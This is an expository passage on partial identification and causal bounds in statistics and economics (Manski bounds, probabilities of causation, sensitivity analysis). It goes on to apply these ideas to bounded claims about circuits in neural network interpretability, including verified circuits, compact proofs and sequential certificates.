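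- The shares reproduce the trial's results. For example, the patients who take the drug and improve when assigned to it belong to four types, so the shares of those four must add up to the observed proportion.

The average effect is the total share of patients who improve only with the drug, minus the total share who improve only without it. Finding the smallest or largest value of this difference under these conditions is a *linear programme*, a standard kind of problem that computers solve quickly. These two values are the bounds on the average effect.

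The method assumes that assignment is random and affects the outcome only through the drug the patient takes. Balke and Pearl applied it to a trial of cholestyramine, a drug for high cholesterol. They counted a patient as improved if cholesterol fell by at least 28 points.

| | Drug group | Placebo group |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug and improved | 47.3% | 0% |
| Took the drug and did not improve | 13.9% | 0% |
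| Did not take the drug and improved | 7.3% | 8.1% |
| Did not take the drug and did not improve | 31.5% | 91.9% |

Nobody in the placebo group took the drug, so we can solve this case by hand. The placebo group shows that 8.1% of patients would improve if nobody took the drug. If everyone took it, the 47.3% in the first row would still improve. Anywhere from none to all of the 38.8% who refused it might also improve, so the total would be between 47.3% and 86.1%. The average effect is therefore between 39.2 and 78.0 percentage points. The trial shows a large benefit even though more than a third of the drug group refused the drug.

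If we also assume that the drug never prevents an improvement, the 7.3% who improved without it would have improved with it too. This raises the lower bound to 46.5 points.

Researchers often avoid the bounds by changing the estimand. The effect among patients who would take the drug if assigned to it is identified, at 46.5 divided by 0.612, or about 76 points. Economists call this the *local average treatment effect*. Manski objects that such researchers give up a relevant question for one they can answer exactly. His objection is strong if the aim is to predict what would happen if everyone took cholestyramine. But for a health service that can only offer the drug, the simple difference between the two groups, 46.5 points, may be the right estimand.

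### What makes bounds sharp

Bounds are *sharp* if no tighter ones follow from the same data and assumptions. We can show this by describing a possible population at each end. For cholestyramine, nobody who refused the drug would have improved with it at the lower end, and everyone who refused it would have improved with it at the upper end. Both populations would produce exactly the results in the table, so no analysis of those results could exclude either one. A linear programme gives sharp bounds because it searches every possible mixture of types.

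Bounds can be correct without being sharp. Kline and Tamer use the term *outer identified set* for a range that certainly contains the truth but may also contain values the evidence excludes. Such a range is still useful because every value outside it is impossible under the assumptions. They advise against choosing an assumption just because it makes sharp bounds easy to derive. Whether bounds are sharp depends on the assumptions a researcher writes down, which often leave out some that the researcher believes.

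A pair of bounds can also hide gaps in the identified set. If the data show only that a number's square is 9, the sharp bounds on the number are −3 and 3, but the identified set contains only those two values.

### How often is a cause necessary and sufficient?

Even a perfect trial can leave a causal quantity open. Suppose that 80% of patients recover with a drug and 30% recover without it, and that everyone follows the assignment. The average effect is identified at 50 percentage points. But we might want to know how many patients recover *because of* the drug, meaning that they would recover with it and not without it. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, call this share the *probability of necessity and sufficiency* (PNS). If p1 is the recovery rate with the drug and p0 the rate without it, they prove that

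max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ PNS ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0)

With rates of 0.8 and 0.3, the PNS is between 0.5 and 0.7. Here are the populations at the two ends:

| Patients who recover | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Only with the drug | 50% | 70% |
| Only without the drug | 0% | 20% |
| Either way | 30% | 10% |
| Neither way | 20% | 0% |

In both populations, 80% of patients recover with the drug and 30% recover without it, but in the second, the drug prevents one patient in five from recovering. If we assume that the drug never prevents a recovery, we can rule out the second population, and the PNS is exactly 0.5.

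Records of patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug can narrow the bounds further. Suppose that 70% of these patients took the drug and recovered, 20% recovered without taking it, and 10% neither took it nor recovered, so that 90% recovered in all. Only 30% would recover if nobody took the drug, so at least 60% recovered because they took it. The PNS is then between 0.6 and 0.7. These records alone would give only an upper bound of 0.8.

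Similar bounds matter in court, where a plaintiff may have to show that a chemical more probably than not caused an illness. Tian and Pearl define the *probability of necessity* as the chance that someone who was exposed and fell ill would have stayed well without the exposure. If nothing else explains the difference in illness rates between exposed and unexposed people, this probability is at least 1 − 1/R, where R is the rate among the exposed divided by the rate among the unexposed. Courts have often required R to be above 2, which guarantees a probability above one half. Because 1 − 1/R is only a lower bound, the true probability can also be above one half for some plaintiffs when R is smaller.

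We need these bounds when studying people because, as Mueller, Li and Pearl point out, we can't observe the same person under both conditions. In a deterministic network we can, so we can calculate the PNS by counting the prompts on which the behaviour occurs with a component intact but not with it ablated. If this happens on 650 of 1,000 prompts, the PNS is exactly 0.65 for those 1,000 prompts and that kind of ablation.

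### Computing bounds for larger problems

A yes-or-no trial has 16 types of patient, but if the outcome has ten levels there are 400. Solving one linear programme of that size is still easy. Finding general formulas for the bounds is harder, but researchers want them because they show how each result affects the answer. Tian and Pearl obtained their formulas with a program by Balke that takes a linear programme in symbols and returns the formulas. They covered only causes and outcomes with two values. Shu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Identification of Probabilities of Causation*, address the case of more than two values, which they say had remained unresolved for decades.

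For trials with imperfect compliance, *Fundamental Limits and Optimal Methods for Sharp Analytical Causal Bounds* (2026) proves that the number of linear formulas needed to give sharp bounds in general grows faster than any polynomial in the problem's size. It also gives a method that produces all the sharp bounds in milliseconds, even for outcomes with many levels, where general-purpose software becomes impractical.

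Bellot and Dhir (2026), in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, trained a transformer to estimate bounds on the answer to a causal question directly from data. They generated random structural causal models, drew a dataset from each one and calculated the true answer. The transformer learned to predict a distribution of possible answers from the dataset, and the ends of that distribution serve as the bounds. Any structural causal model whose observed variables are discrete has an equivalent with finitely many hidden states, so the random models can cover every possibility. They prove that the bounds converge to the identified set as the data grow, provided that the transformer is large enough and training succeeds.

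With 100 data points on two yes-or-no variables, the transformer produced intervals with an average width of 0.67 in 9 milliseconds. An older sampling method produced intervals with an average width of 0.71 and took over a second. Both had full coverage. But exact formulas exist for problems this small, so the experiment doesn't show how well the transformer would do on problems without them, where it is most needed. A peak at 0.4 in the predicted distribution may also reflect which models the researchers generated most often, rather than evidence that 0.4 is the most likely answer.

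Many methods work only if the outcome is discrete or has known limits, as *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) notes in a review of earlier work. Manski's original bounds are infinite for an outcome such as income, which has no maximum. Combining Manski and Pepper's two monotone assumptions avoids this problem. In the tutoring example, the range from 0 to 0.2 follows from the two observed averages and doesn't depend on the test's minimum and maximum scores.

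### Bounds and confidence intervals

With a limited sample, we also have to estimate the ends of the identified set.

Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people a yes-or-no question, 800 answer, and half of those say yes. The share of yes among all 1,000 is 40% if everyone who didn't answer would have said no, and 60% if they would all have said yes, so the estimated identified set is 40% to 60%. If we take the response rate as known, a 95% confidence interval for the whole set runs from about 37.2% to 62.8%. With 100,000 people and the same proportions, it would run from 39.7% to 60.3%. Surveying more people would never bring the width below 20 points unless a larger proportion of them answered.

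Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, observe that we may want the interval to cover only the true share instead of the whole set. The true share can't be close to both 40% and 60%. If it is 40%, the only serious risk is that we have estimated the lower end too high. We can therefore extend each end by 1.645 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96, which gives a slightly shorter interval, from 37.7% to 62.3%.

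This shortcut fails when almost everyone answers. The two ends are then so close together that errors in both directions matter, and a 95% interval may contain the true value only 90% of the time. Imbens and Manski proposed a correction that raises the multiplier from 1.645 back to 1.96 as the set shrinks to a point. Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that their general proof relied on an unstated assumption that estimates of the set's width become unusually precise when the width is near zero. He also constructed alternative intervals, including some that don't need this assumption.

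Estimated bounds can also be too narrow. Under some assumptions, the lower bound is the largest of several averages. In a small sample, chance has often inflated the largest average, so the estimated lower bound tends to be too high. Manski and Pepper describe this bias and a way to correct for it.

### How wrong can an assumption be?

An assumption may be false but nearly true. *Sensitivity analysis* replaces it with a weaker version that allows violations up to a chosen size and calculates how the bounds change with that size.

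In the tutoring example, we get a single answer of 0.2 by assuming that the two groups of students would do equally well under the same conditions. If their averages could instead differ by up to c, then a is between 0.7 − c and 0.7 + c, and b is between 0.5 − c and 0.5 + c, as long as these bounds stay between 0 and 1.

| Largest allowed difference (c) | Average effect of tutoring |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 |
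| 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 |
| 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.5 |
| 0.7 or more | −0.38 to 0.62 |

The last row matches the range without assumptions. *Assessing Sensitivity to Unconfoundedness* (Masten, Poirier and Zhang, 2024) provides a similar method that uses a different measure of the violation. Its bounds also widen to the no-assumptions range.

The conclusion that tutoring helps on average holds whenever c is below 0.2. This threshold is the *breakdown point*, the smallest violation at which a conclusion no longer follows. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) traces the idea to work by Horowitz and Manski in 1995 and extends it to several assumptions at once. We could let the groups differ by up to c1 if both had tutoring and by up to c0 if neither did. The lower bound on the effect is then 0.2 − 0.4c1 − 0.6c0, so the conclusion holds until c1 reaches 0.5 if c0 is 0, but only until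 c0 reaches 0.33 if c1 is 0. The *breakdown frontier* is the line of combinations of c1 and c0 at which the lower bound is zero.

*A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) applies this idea to studies that compare how two groups change after a policy affects one of them. Such studies assume that the groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy, and that nobody reacted before it began. The frontier shows, for each size of one violation, how large the other can be before the conclusion no longer follows.

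A breakdown point does not show how large the actual violation is. A breakdown point of 0.2 is reassuring if students who signed up for tutoring were 0.02 ahead on last year's test, but not very reassuring if they were 0.15 ahead. Conclusions can also be fragile. In *Bounding Average Treatment Effects using Linear Programming*, Lafférs (2015) studied how parents' schooling affects their children's and found that even mild departures from the usual assumptions may widen the bounds substantially.

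### Are the bounds too wide to use?

The main objection to partial identification is that the bounds are often too wide to guide action. A school that learns that tutoring changes scores by between −0.38 and 0.62 still doesn't know whether to offer it. Mueller (2021), in a thesis on probabilities of causation, says that bounds are often "too loose to be informative", but also that the assumptions behind single answers are often too strong to defend. Mueller looks for narrower bounds by using a causal model and more detailed data about individuals. Kline and Tamer reply that a researcher who insists on a single answer may have to abandon the question, and so learn even less.

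Bounds are also sometimes narrow enough to challenge existing estimates, such as those of how much an extra year of schooling raises wages. Manski and Pepper (1998), in *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling*, obtained fairly tight bounds by adding a third monotone assumption to the two above, although the third had little effect alone. *Concave-Monotone Treatment Response and Monotone Treatment Selection* adds the assumption that each further year raises wages by no more than the one before. Its upper bounds fall in the lower part of the range of earlier single estimates, so anyone who accepts the assumptions has reason to think that many of those estimates were too high.

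How narrow the bounds need to be depends on the decision. If we know only that the effect of tutoring is between 0 and 0.2, we can still reject it when it costs as much as a gain of 0.3 is worth, or offer it to everyone when it is free.

When the bounds include both benefit and harm, Manski suggests choosing the policy with the smallest *maximum regret*. Regret is the difference between the best result the school could have achieved and the result it gets. If the effect is between −0.38 and 0.62, the maximum regret is 0.62 when nobody gets tutoring, 0.38 when everyone does, and about 0.24 when a random 62% of students do.

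Manski applies the same reasoning to drug doses that no trial has tested. Suppose that a trial compares a full dose with no drug and counts patients as well if they have neither the disease nor side effects. Without the drug, 40% are well. On the full dose, 50% are well, 40% are free of the disease but have side effects, and 10% still have the disease. If a larger dose can only cure more patients and cause side effects in more patients, then the share who would be well on a half dose could be anywhere from 0% to 90%. Even with a range this wide, the rule gives a definite answer. It assigns 44% of patients to the half dose and the rest to the full dose.

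The bounds alone don't determine these choices. A school that cared only about the worst possible average score would give tutoring to everyone, because the lowest possible average is 0.42 with tutoring and 0.20 without it. A school with well-founded opinions about which effects are likely could maximise the expected score. Some people object to treating similar students differently. Manski answers that each has the same chance of a place. Assigning places at random also helps if the school faces the same decision every year, because the first year serves as an experiment whose results the school can use to narrow the bounds before it decides again.

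## What would a bounded claim about a network look like?

When several circuits could explain a behaviour, we could report what holds across every explanation that fits the evidence, as economists do. We would choose a set of candidate explanations, a test they must pass and a tolerance. We would then report the smallest and largest values of the quantity of interest among the candidates that pass.

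For circuits, let s(C) be the score of circuit C when everything else is ablated, s(G) the score of the full network and δ the tolerance. The passing circuits are

P(δ) = {C : |s(C) − s(G)| ≤ δ}

The bounds on a quantity Q, such as the number of heads in the circuit, are the minimum and maximum of Q(C) over P(δ). If the two are equal, Q is identified relative to that test, tolerance and set of candidates.

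### Three heads, any two of which suffice

Suppose three attention heads each add 2 to the logit difference in favour of the correct name, and the rest of the model subtracts 3. The logit difference is 3 with all three heads, 1 with any two, −1 with any one and −3 with none. If a circuit passes when its logit difference is within 2 of the full model's, the three pairs of heads and the full set of three pass. These four circuits are also the only ones that give the correct name the higher logit.

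| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Head 1 is in the circuit | Not identified: true of three passing circuits, false of one |
| The circuit has two heads | Not identified: it has two or three |
| The smallest circuit has two heads | Identified: true |
| Every circuit contains head 1 or head 2 | Identified: true |

The last claim is true because a circuit without heads 1 and 2 has at most head 3, which isn't enough. We would miss this if we reported the heads one at a time. We would only learn that each head is in some passing circuits and missing from others, which is also true of a model in which any single head suffices. In that model, head 3 alone would pass, so the claim about heads 1 and 2 would be false.

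The answers also depend on the tolerance:

| Tolerance | Passing circuits | Is head 1 in the circuit? | Number of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | All three heads only | Yes | 3 |
| 2 to just under 4 | Any two or more | Open | 2 to 3 |
| 4 to just under 6 | Any one or more | Open | 1 to 3 |

A researcher with a tolerance of 1 would therefore find a unique circuit. That circuit would correctly show which heads the model needs to reproduce its usual margin, but not which heads it needs to get the name right.

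In the tutoring example from economics, one value in the range is the true effect, but perhaps none of the smaller circuits is the true one, since all three heads are active when nobody intervenes. The range of circuits is still useful, because anything true of every passing circuit is true of whichever one a researcher prefers.

### Sets of good models

Statisticians already use a similar construction for predictive models. Very different models often predict the same data about equally well, a pattern known as the Rashomon effect. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines the good models in a class as those whose expected error is at most ε above that of a reference model. To measure how much each good model relies on a variable, one replaces the variable's values with random draws and sees how much the model's error changes. *Model class reliance* is the range of this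 measure across all the good models. Every good model relies heavily on the variable if the lower end of the range is high, and none does if the upper end is low.

The range is exact if we can list every good model. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) does this for small decision trees, and samples them when there are too many to list. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) records each good model's reliance on all the variables together, instead of a separate range for each variable. This preserves trade-offs, such as a good model needing either of two variables but not both, much like the claim about heads 1 and 2.

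*The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) objects that model class reliance gives "only a range of what values are possible" and no estimate of a variable's importance. It instead considers how importance is distributed over the good models. But a distribution depends on how we count the models. Head 1 is in three of the four passing circuits, or two of three if we exclude the circuit with a spare head, and neither fraction is the probability that the model uses head 1.

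### Published ranges for circuits and features

No published study seems to report the range of a quantity over every circuit that passes a fixed test in a language model, so the three-head example is an illustration, not an established method. Méloux and colleagues listed all 85 perfect circuits in a tiny network, but they wanted to count explanations rather than find what they had in common. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies ranges for the size of the smallest sufficient set of heads, such as three to five heads for recalling capital cities in one small language model.

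Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much a conclusion about a circuit depends on the analyst. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document how high-risk AI systems work, and Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts would file the same account. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of defensible settings, including the search objective, ablation method, score and size threshold. A fixed program turned each of the 7,561 resulting circuits into a statement about its size and dominant layers.

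The circuits produced nine different statements. The most common (41%) described a large circuit in the early layers, and the next most common (28%) described a small circuit in the late layers. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. Much of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of the same size, the dominant layers differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits.

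These results vary across analysts' choices, and therefore across different estimands. They do not give the range across circuits that pass a given test. Many of the circuits would also fail a demanding test. A third had only ten edges, and average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size. The range across circuits that are at least 90% accurate under one fixed ablation could be much narrower.

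Mahale calls the 73% a lower bound because the software left out some defensible options, such as Li and Janson's optimal ablation. Adding options can only widen a range or leave it the same, but it can lower a rate of disagreement if most of the new circuits agree with the most common statement.

For features, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, construct a set of possible concepts for each neuron. They assume that a neuron's concept is the one, from a fixed list, that best matches its activity over all possible images. The best match in a sample of images may not be the best match overall, so Yan et al. repeat the search on resampled data. The resulting set contains the right concept with a guaranteed probability.

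They also prove a bound on the sampling error. If the measure of fit is accuracy, n is the number of images and K the number of concepts, then with probability 1 − α every estimate is within

√(ln(2K/α) / 2n)

of the true value. With 10,000 images, 1,000 concepts and α = 0.05, this is 2.3 percentage points. The right concept could therefore be any whose estimated accuracy is within 4.6 points of the highest.

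This set covers a different kind of uncertainty from the range over circuits. With unlimited images, it would shrink to one concept unless the best concepts tied exactly. Yan and colleagues give the example of a neuron in a chest X-ray model that seems to detect cloudy lungs but actually responds to one hospital's markings. If the markings appeared on exactly the images with cloudy lungs, the two concepts would fit equally well on any number of images.

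### Searches give narrow ranges and proofs give wide ones

GPT-2 small has far too many possible circuits to test one by one, so a researcher must either search for passing circuits or prove something about all of them. A search finds only some of the passing circuits, so the range it gives may be too narrow. If a search of the three-head model finds heads 1 and 2, then heads 1 and 3, and stops, the researcher may wrongly conclude that every passing circuit contains head 1. Similarly, Chen and colleagues' 20 circuits had 11 edges in common, but a 21st circuit might lack some of them.

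Circuit searches are also sensitive to their data. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that using different examples of the same concept can produce a substantially different circuit, and proposes stability guarantees. But a search that returns the same circuit every time can still miss other circuits that pass the same test.

A proof has the opposite problem. Suppose we can't run the three-head model's circuits but can prove that each head adds between 1 and 3 to the logit difference. A single head gives at most 0, which is more than 2 below the full model's score, so no single head passes. Two heads give between −1 and 3, so they might pass. The smallest circuit therefore has two or three heads. This range is certain to contain the right answer but is wider than necessary, because the proof allows for heads weaker than the real ones.

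We can often combine the two methods, because a search is well suited to showing that some circuit has a property, but only a proof can show that all of them do. For example, any search that finds a passing circuit with two heads shows that the smallest passing circuit has at most two. The proof shows that it has at least two, so it has exactly two.

### Circuits with provable guarantees

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use *verifiers*, programs that prove statements about a network's outputs over a continuous region of inputs. To test a circuit, they join a copy of it to the full network so that both receive the same input. The verifier tries to prove that the outputs of the circuit and the network differ by at most δ for every input in the region. In a similar test, they vary the values that replace the ablated components instead of the input.

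They compared this with the usual method of checking a circuit on sample inputs. Both methods started with the whole network and removed one component at a time, as long as the rest still passed the check.

| Images | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Average time, sampled | Average time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.3 s | 612 s |
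| Traffic signs | 28% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.1 s | 991 s |
| Small photographs | 47% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.2 s | 2,971 s |

All the proved circuits hold throughout the region, by construction. Most of the sampled circuits fail on some input close to those tested, so a collection of circuits that pass on sample inputs would contain many that should be excluded. But we learn nothing about the other circuits by proving that one passes.

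Their result on *blocking sets* is more relevant to bounded claims. A blocking set is a group of components at least one of which appears in every passing circuit. In the three-head model, heads 1 and 2 form a blocking set because every passing circuit contains head 1 or head 2. The other two pairs are also blocking sets. No single head is in all three pairs, so a passing circuit needs at least two heads.

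Hadad and colleagues prove that this works in general if adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail, a property they call *monotonicity*. If the full network fails when a group of components is removed, that group is a blocking set, and every smaller circuit that lacks the whole group fails too. In a model with 100 components, one failed test after removing two components rules out all 2^98 circuits that lack both. A passing circuit must therefore include at least one component from every blocking set, so the size of the smallest set that does this for the known blocking sets is a lower limit on the size of a passing circuit. Finding more blocking sets never lowers this limit, and with enough of them it reaches the size of the smallest passing circuit.

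Monotonicity often fails for ordinary ablation tests. Indirect object identification in GPT-2 involves heads that lower the correct name's score, and adding one of these to a circuit could make it fail. Hadad and colleagues give a simple example with six components whose outputs are combined by XOR:

x2, x1, x1, x1 XOR x2, x1 XOR x2, 0

The repeated terms cancel, so the network outputs x2. The first component alone passes, the first two together fail, and the first three pass. If a search reached the first three components and tried removing one at a time, every removal would make the circuit fail, so the search would stop and report a circuit three times as large as necessary.

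They obtain monotonicity with a stricter test, which requires the circuit to work for every input in the region and every combination of values that the ablated components could take. Moving a component into the circuit then just gives it one of the values already allowed. The test must therefore allow any mixture of possible activations, including mixtures that no single input produces, like the states Bleher objected to. A circuit could work in every normal state and still fail the test in one of these, so the resulting lower limit may not apply to circuits that need to work only in normal states.

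In Hadad and colleagues' experiments, the lower limit on circuit size never exceeded the size of the circuits they found. In some runs the two were equal, which identified the size of the smallest circuit exactly. The networks were small vision models whose components were neurons or image filters, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models. Verifiers also often use approximate bounds to save time, so they may fail to certify a circuit that works.

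### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLPs, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. According to their explanation, the head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the number one below it, and then copies the number it attends to.

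The explanation leaves out small effects, such as those of the numbers' positions. In a proof, the researchers assume that everything unexplained takes whatever values would hurt accuracy most, which they call *pessimal ablation*. The resulting bound therefore holds for every network that fits the explanation, including the real one.

There are about 17 million possible sequences, few enough to test individually. The proofs save work by covering many sequences at once. For example, one proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. It shows that if the network is right on certain simplified versions of a sequence, it is also right on the original. If the network is wrong on any of these simplified versions, the proof counts the original as wrong too, so the bound is below the true accuracy.

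| Method | Accuracy is at least | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Test every sequence | 99.9% | 2^47 |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 2^25 |
| Also use how the head attends and copies | 70.2% | 2^21 |
| The same, without a trick for adding bounds | 34.9% | 2^21 |
| Approximate one of the matrices more crudely | Almost 0% | 2^21 |

The true accuracy is identified, since the researchers could test every sequence. The range from 70.2% to 100% is wide because of shortcuts in the proof, not ambiguous evidence. This range is an outer identified set in Kline and Tamer's sense.

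The width of the range can indicate how well an explanation fits the network. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of the same kind, bounds tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to grade explanations from any source by their accuracy and simplicity. An explanation doesn't have to be unique to be graded. If two different explanations each give a valid lower bound on the network's accuracy, that accuracy is at least the higher of the two bounds.

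The main obstacle to proving useful bounds for larger networks is that small errors build up, and deeper networks have more steps where this can happen. Suppose a calculation adds up 100 errors, each either 0.1 or −0.1. If their signs are independent and random, the total is typically about 1, but a proof that doesn't account for the signs has to allow for 10. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, the worst-case error of the matrices' product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless.

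One suggestion is to replace worst-case bounds with estimates of what typically happens. The estimates would be tighter, but they would depend on an identifying assumption, that the errors behave typically. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) hope to keep guarantees by adapting methods physicists use to ignore fine detail safely, but so far this is a research agenda without results.

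### An exact range when some units are hidden

For very small networks, we can sometimes calculate the identified set. He and colleagues do this for *integrated information* (φ), a measure of how far a system works as a whole. To calculate φ, one considers every way of cutting connections between parts of the system, selects the cut that does the least damage per connection, and reports that cut's total damage in bits. Some researchers equate φ with consciousness, which is very controversial. It is a useful test case here because it depends on a network's internal workings and can be computed exactly for a few units.

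The first example has two networks that behave identically. In the recurrent network, each of four units reads the other three and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The units are noisy and give the right output with probabilities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. In the feed-forward network, the units form a chain, and each copies the one before it with probability 0.697. The experimenter sets one unit and reads the output two steps later.

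A unit that is right with probability p has a *fidelity* of 2p − 1, and the fidelities of successive units multiply. In the recurrent network, the input reaches the output with a fidelity of 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 = 0.155. In the chain, it passes through two links, for a fidelity of 0.394 × 0.394 = 0.155. Both outputs therefore match the input 57.8% of the time. But φ is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain, because cutting off the other units' influence on the chain's first unit changes nothing.

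No number of these trials can determine which network we have. If we also record one unit inside the network, we reach odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and if we record all four, we reach them after about four. Reading the output after one step or three steps would also distinguish the two networks. However, He et al. prove that every recurrent network of this general type has a feed-forward twin for any single delay we choose.

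They then suppose that an experimenter can set all four units of a recurrent network of the same kind but can record only three of them, one step later. The three recorded units are each right with probability 0.822. The hidden unit's reliability affects only its own next output, which nobody records, so it could be anything from 0.5 to 1. If q is the product of the four reliabilities, m the lowest of them and r the number of units that share the lowest value, then

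φ = min{ r q log₂(2m), q log₂(16q), −log₂ q }

| Hidden unit's reliability | φ in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.19 |
| Just below 0.822 | 0.33 |
| Exactly equal to the others | 1.13 |
| Just above 0.822 | 0.98 |
| 0.872 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 0.85 |

φ therefore lies between 0 and 1.13 bits, which is nearly the whole range possible for four units (0 to 1.21). No reliability gives a value between 0.33 and 0.85, because φ jumps when a different cut begins to determine it. The upper bound of 1.13 requires an exact tie between all four units. Without one, φ could be at most about 1.04.

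A 95% confidence interval for φ must contain the true value at least 95% of the time, whether that value is 0 or 1.13 bits. The data look the same in both cases, so the interval must contain both values at least 90% of the time. Its average width is therefore at least 0.9 × 1.13 = 1.02 bits, however much data of the same kind is collected. With the recorded reliabilities of 0.78, 0.80 and 0.83, and no exact ties, the minimum is lower, at about 0.3 bits.

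We can identify the hidden fourth unit's reliability, and therefore φ, either by recording that unit or by recording the same three units one step later, because the hidden unit has influenced them by then. If we start from a known state, the correlations between pairs of recorded units give their individual fidelities, which are all 0.645 here. The three units together give the product of all four fidelities, 0.173. Dividing this by 0.645³ gives 0.645 for the hidden unit, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.822. This assumes we know the wiring and that each unit is equally reliable in every state. With limited data, a hidden reliability this close to the jump would still leave φ uncertain.

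He and colleagues also tested both remedies on eight random four-unit networks of a different type. With the largest number of trials, the average width of the range was 0.21 bits with three units recorded after one step. It fell to 0.034 bits with the fourth unit also recorded, and to 0.035 bits with the later recording of the same three units.

Even here, calculating the range takes work. With noisy recordings, they repeatedly halved regions of possible reliabilities and discarded those that the data excluded. Stopping early makes the range too wide, because it leaves regions that more calculation would exclude. In three of the four networks they tried, going from 6 to 12 rounds of halving reduced the gap between the calculated range and values known to be possible from about 0.4 bits to 0.1. In the fourth, the gap almost disappeared.

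He and colleagues prove that when two units are hidden, recordings of the other units, however long, depend only on the product of the two hidden fidelities, so a later recording does not help. Fidelities of 0.40 and 0.80 give the same recordings as 0.50 and 0.64, since both products are 0.32, but φ differs. In their five-unit example, this leaves about a third of φ undetermined. Setting one of the hidden units to a chosen value, even once, makes the recordings of the two networks differ.

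## How many experiments does it take to settle a claim?

Unlimited data would settle any identified claim, but researchers can run only a limited number of interventions. Suppose we want to know whether a set of attention heads controls a model's answer on more than 90% of prompts. If the set controls the answer on 92 of the 100 prompts we try, the true share could still be 88%.

The bounds on integrated information described above come from He and colleagues, who also work out how many trials it takes to settle a claim. The number depends on how hard it is to distinguish the actual network from the nearest one in which the claim is false.

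### The distance to the nearest counterexample

In language models, He and colleagues mostly use a form of activation patching. A base prompt and a donor prompt differ only in which name occurs twice, so their correct answers differ. They copy the chosen attention heads' outputs from the donor prompt's run into the base prompt's run, at the last token only. A trial succeeds if the model then prefers the donor's answer. The claim is that a set of heads has a success rate above 0.90 over all prompt pairs of this kind.

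Suppose the true rate is 0.92. The nearest rate that makes the claim false is 0.90. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of 0.92 over 0.90 by 0.92/0.90, or 1.022, and each failure multiplies them by 0.08/0.10, or 0.8. The natural logarithm of the odds therefore grows by an average of

D = 0.92 ln(0.92/0.90) + 0.08 ln(0.08/0.10) = 0.00237

per trial. This is the *information distance* between the two rates. Let α be the highest acceptable probability of asserting the claim if it is false. He and colleagues prove that any method that respects this limit and is sure to assert the true claim eventually needs at least

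log(1/α) / D

trials on average. For α = 0.05, the numerator is ln 20, or about 3.00, so the minimum is about 1,260 trials.

| True success rate | Information distance from 0.90 | Minimum average number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0713 | 42 |
| 0.95 | 0.0167 | 179 |
| 0.92 | 0.00237 | 1,260 |
| 0.91 | 0.000573 | 5,230 |
| 0.901 | 0.00000557 | 538,000 |

Close to the threshold, the distance shrinks with the square of the gap, so halving the gap means it takes about four times as many experiments to settle the claim.

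Other claims involve several unknown quantities and several kinds of experiment. The general definition is

D* = max over w of min over θ′ of Σ w_a KL(P_a(θ) ‖ P_a(θ′))

Here θ is the actual mechanism, θ′ is any mechanism that makes the claim false, and w_a is the share of trials given to experiment a. KL is the information distance between the results the two mechanisms predict for that experiment. The researcher does not have to know the best division of trials beforehand, because He and colleagues give a design that learns it as the trials proceed and approaches the minimum as α gets smaller.

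If D* is zero, the probability of asserting the claim never exceeds α, however many trials we run. D* is zero whenever a mechanism that makes the claim false is observationally equivalent to the actual one.

### Knowing when to stop

Someone who checks the success rate after every prompt and stops when it looks high enough will often stop on a lucky streak. A *certificate* is a stopping rule that keeps the chance of ever asserting a false claim to at most α, even if the researcher checks after every trial for as long as they like.

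We can think of testing a claim as a series of bets. The researcher starts with one coin and bets on each trial at odds that would be fair, or worse than fair, if the claim were false. If the claim is false, the chance of ever reaching 20 coins is at most 5%, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. A researcher who asserts the claim only on reaching 20 coins therefore has at most a 5% chance of asserting it falsely.

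A small number of experiments rarely settles a close question. For example, if the true rate is 0.92, any certificate at the 5% level has at most about a 26% chance of succeeding within 100 trials.

Researchers more often measure the success rate on a batch of prompts and treat it as the true rate. If the true rate is 0.89, the measured rate on 100 prompts will exceed 0.90 about a third of the time. Testing several sets of heads and reporting the best one makes such errors more likely.

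He and colleagues measured how often this happens, using 855 claims about Pythia-160M. Each claim stated that a task needed one head fewer than it did, and was false for every set of heads their search had proposed.

| Batch taken at face value | False claims asserted | Asserted among the 179 claims false by at most two points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts | 12% | 38% |
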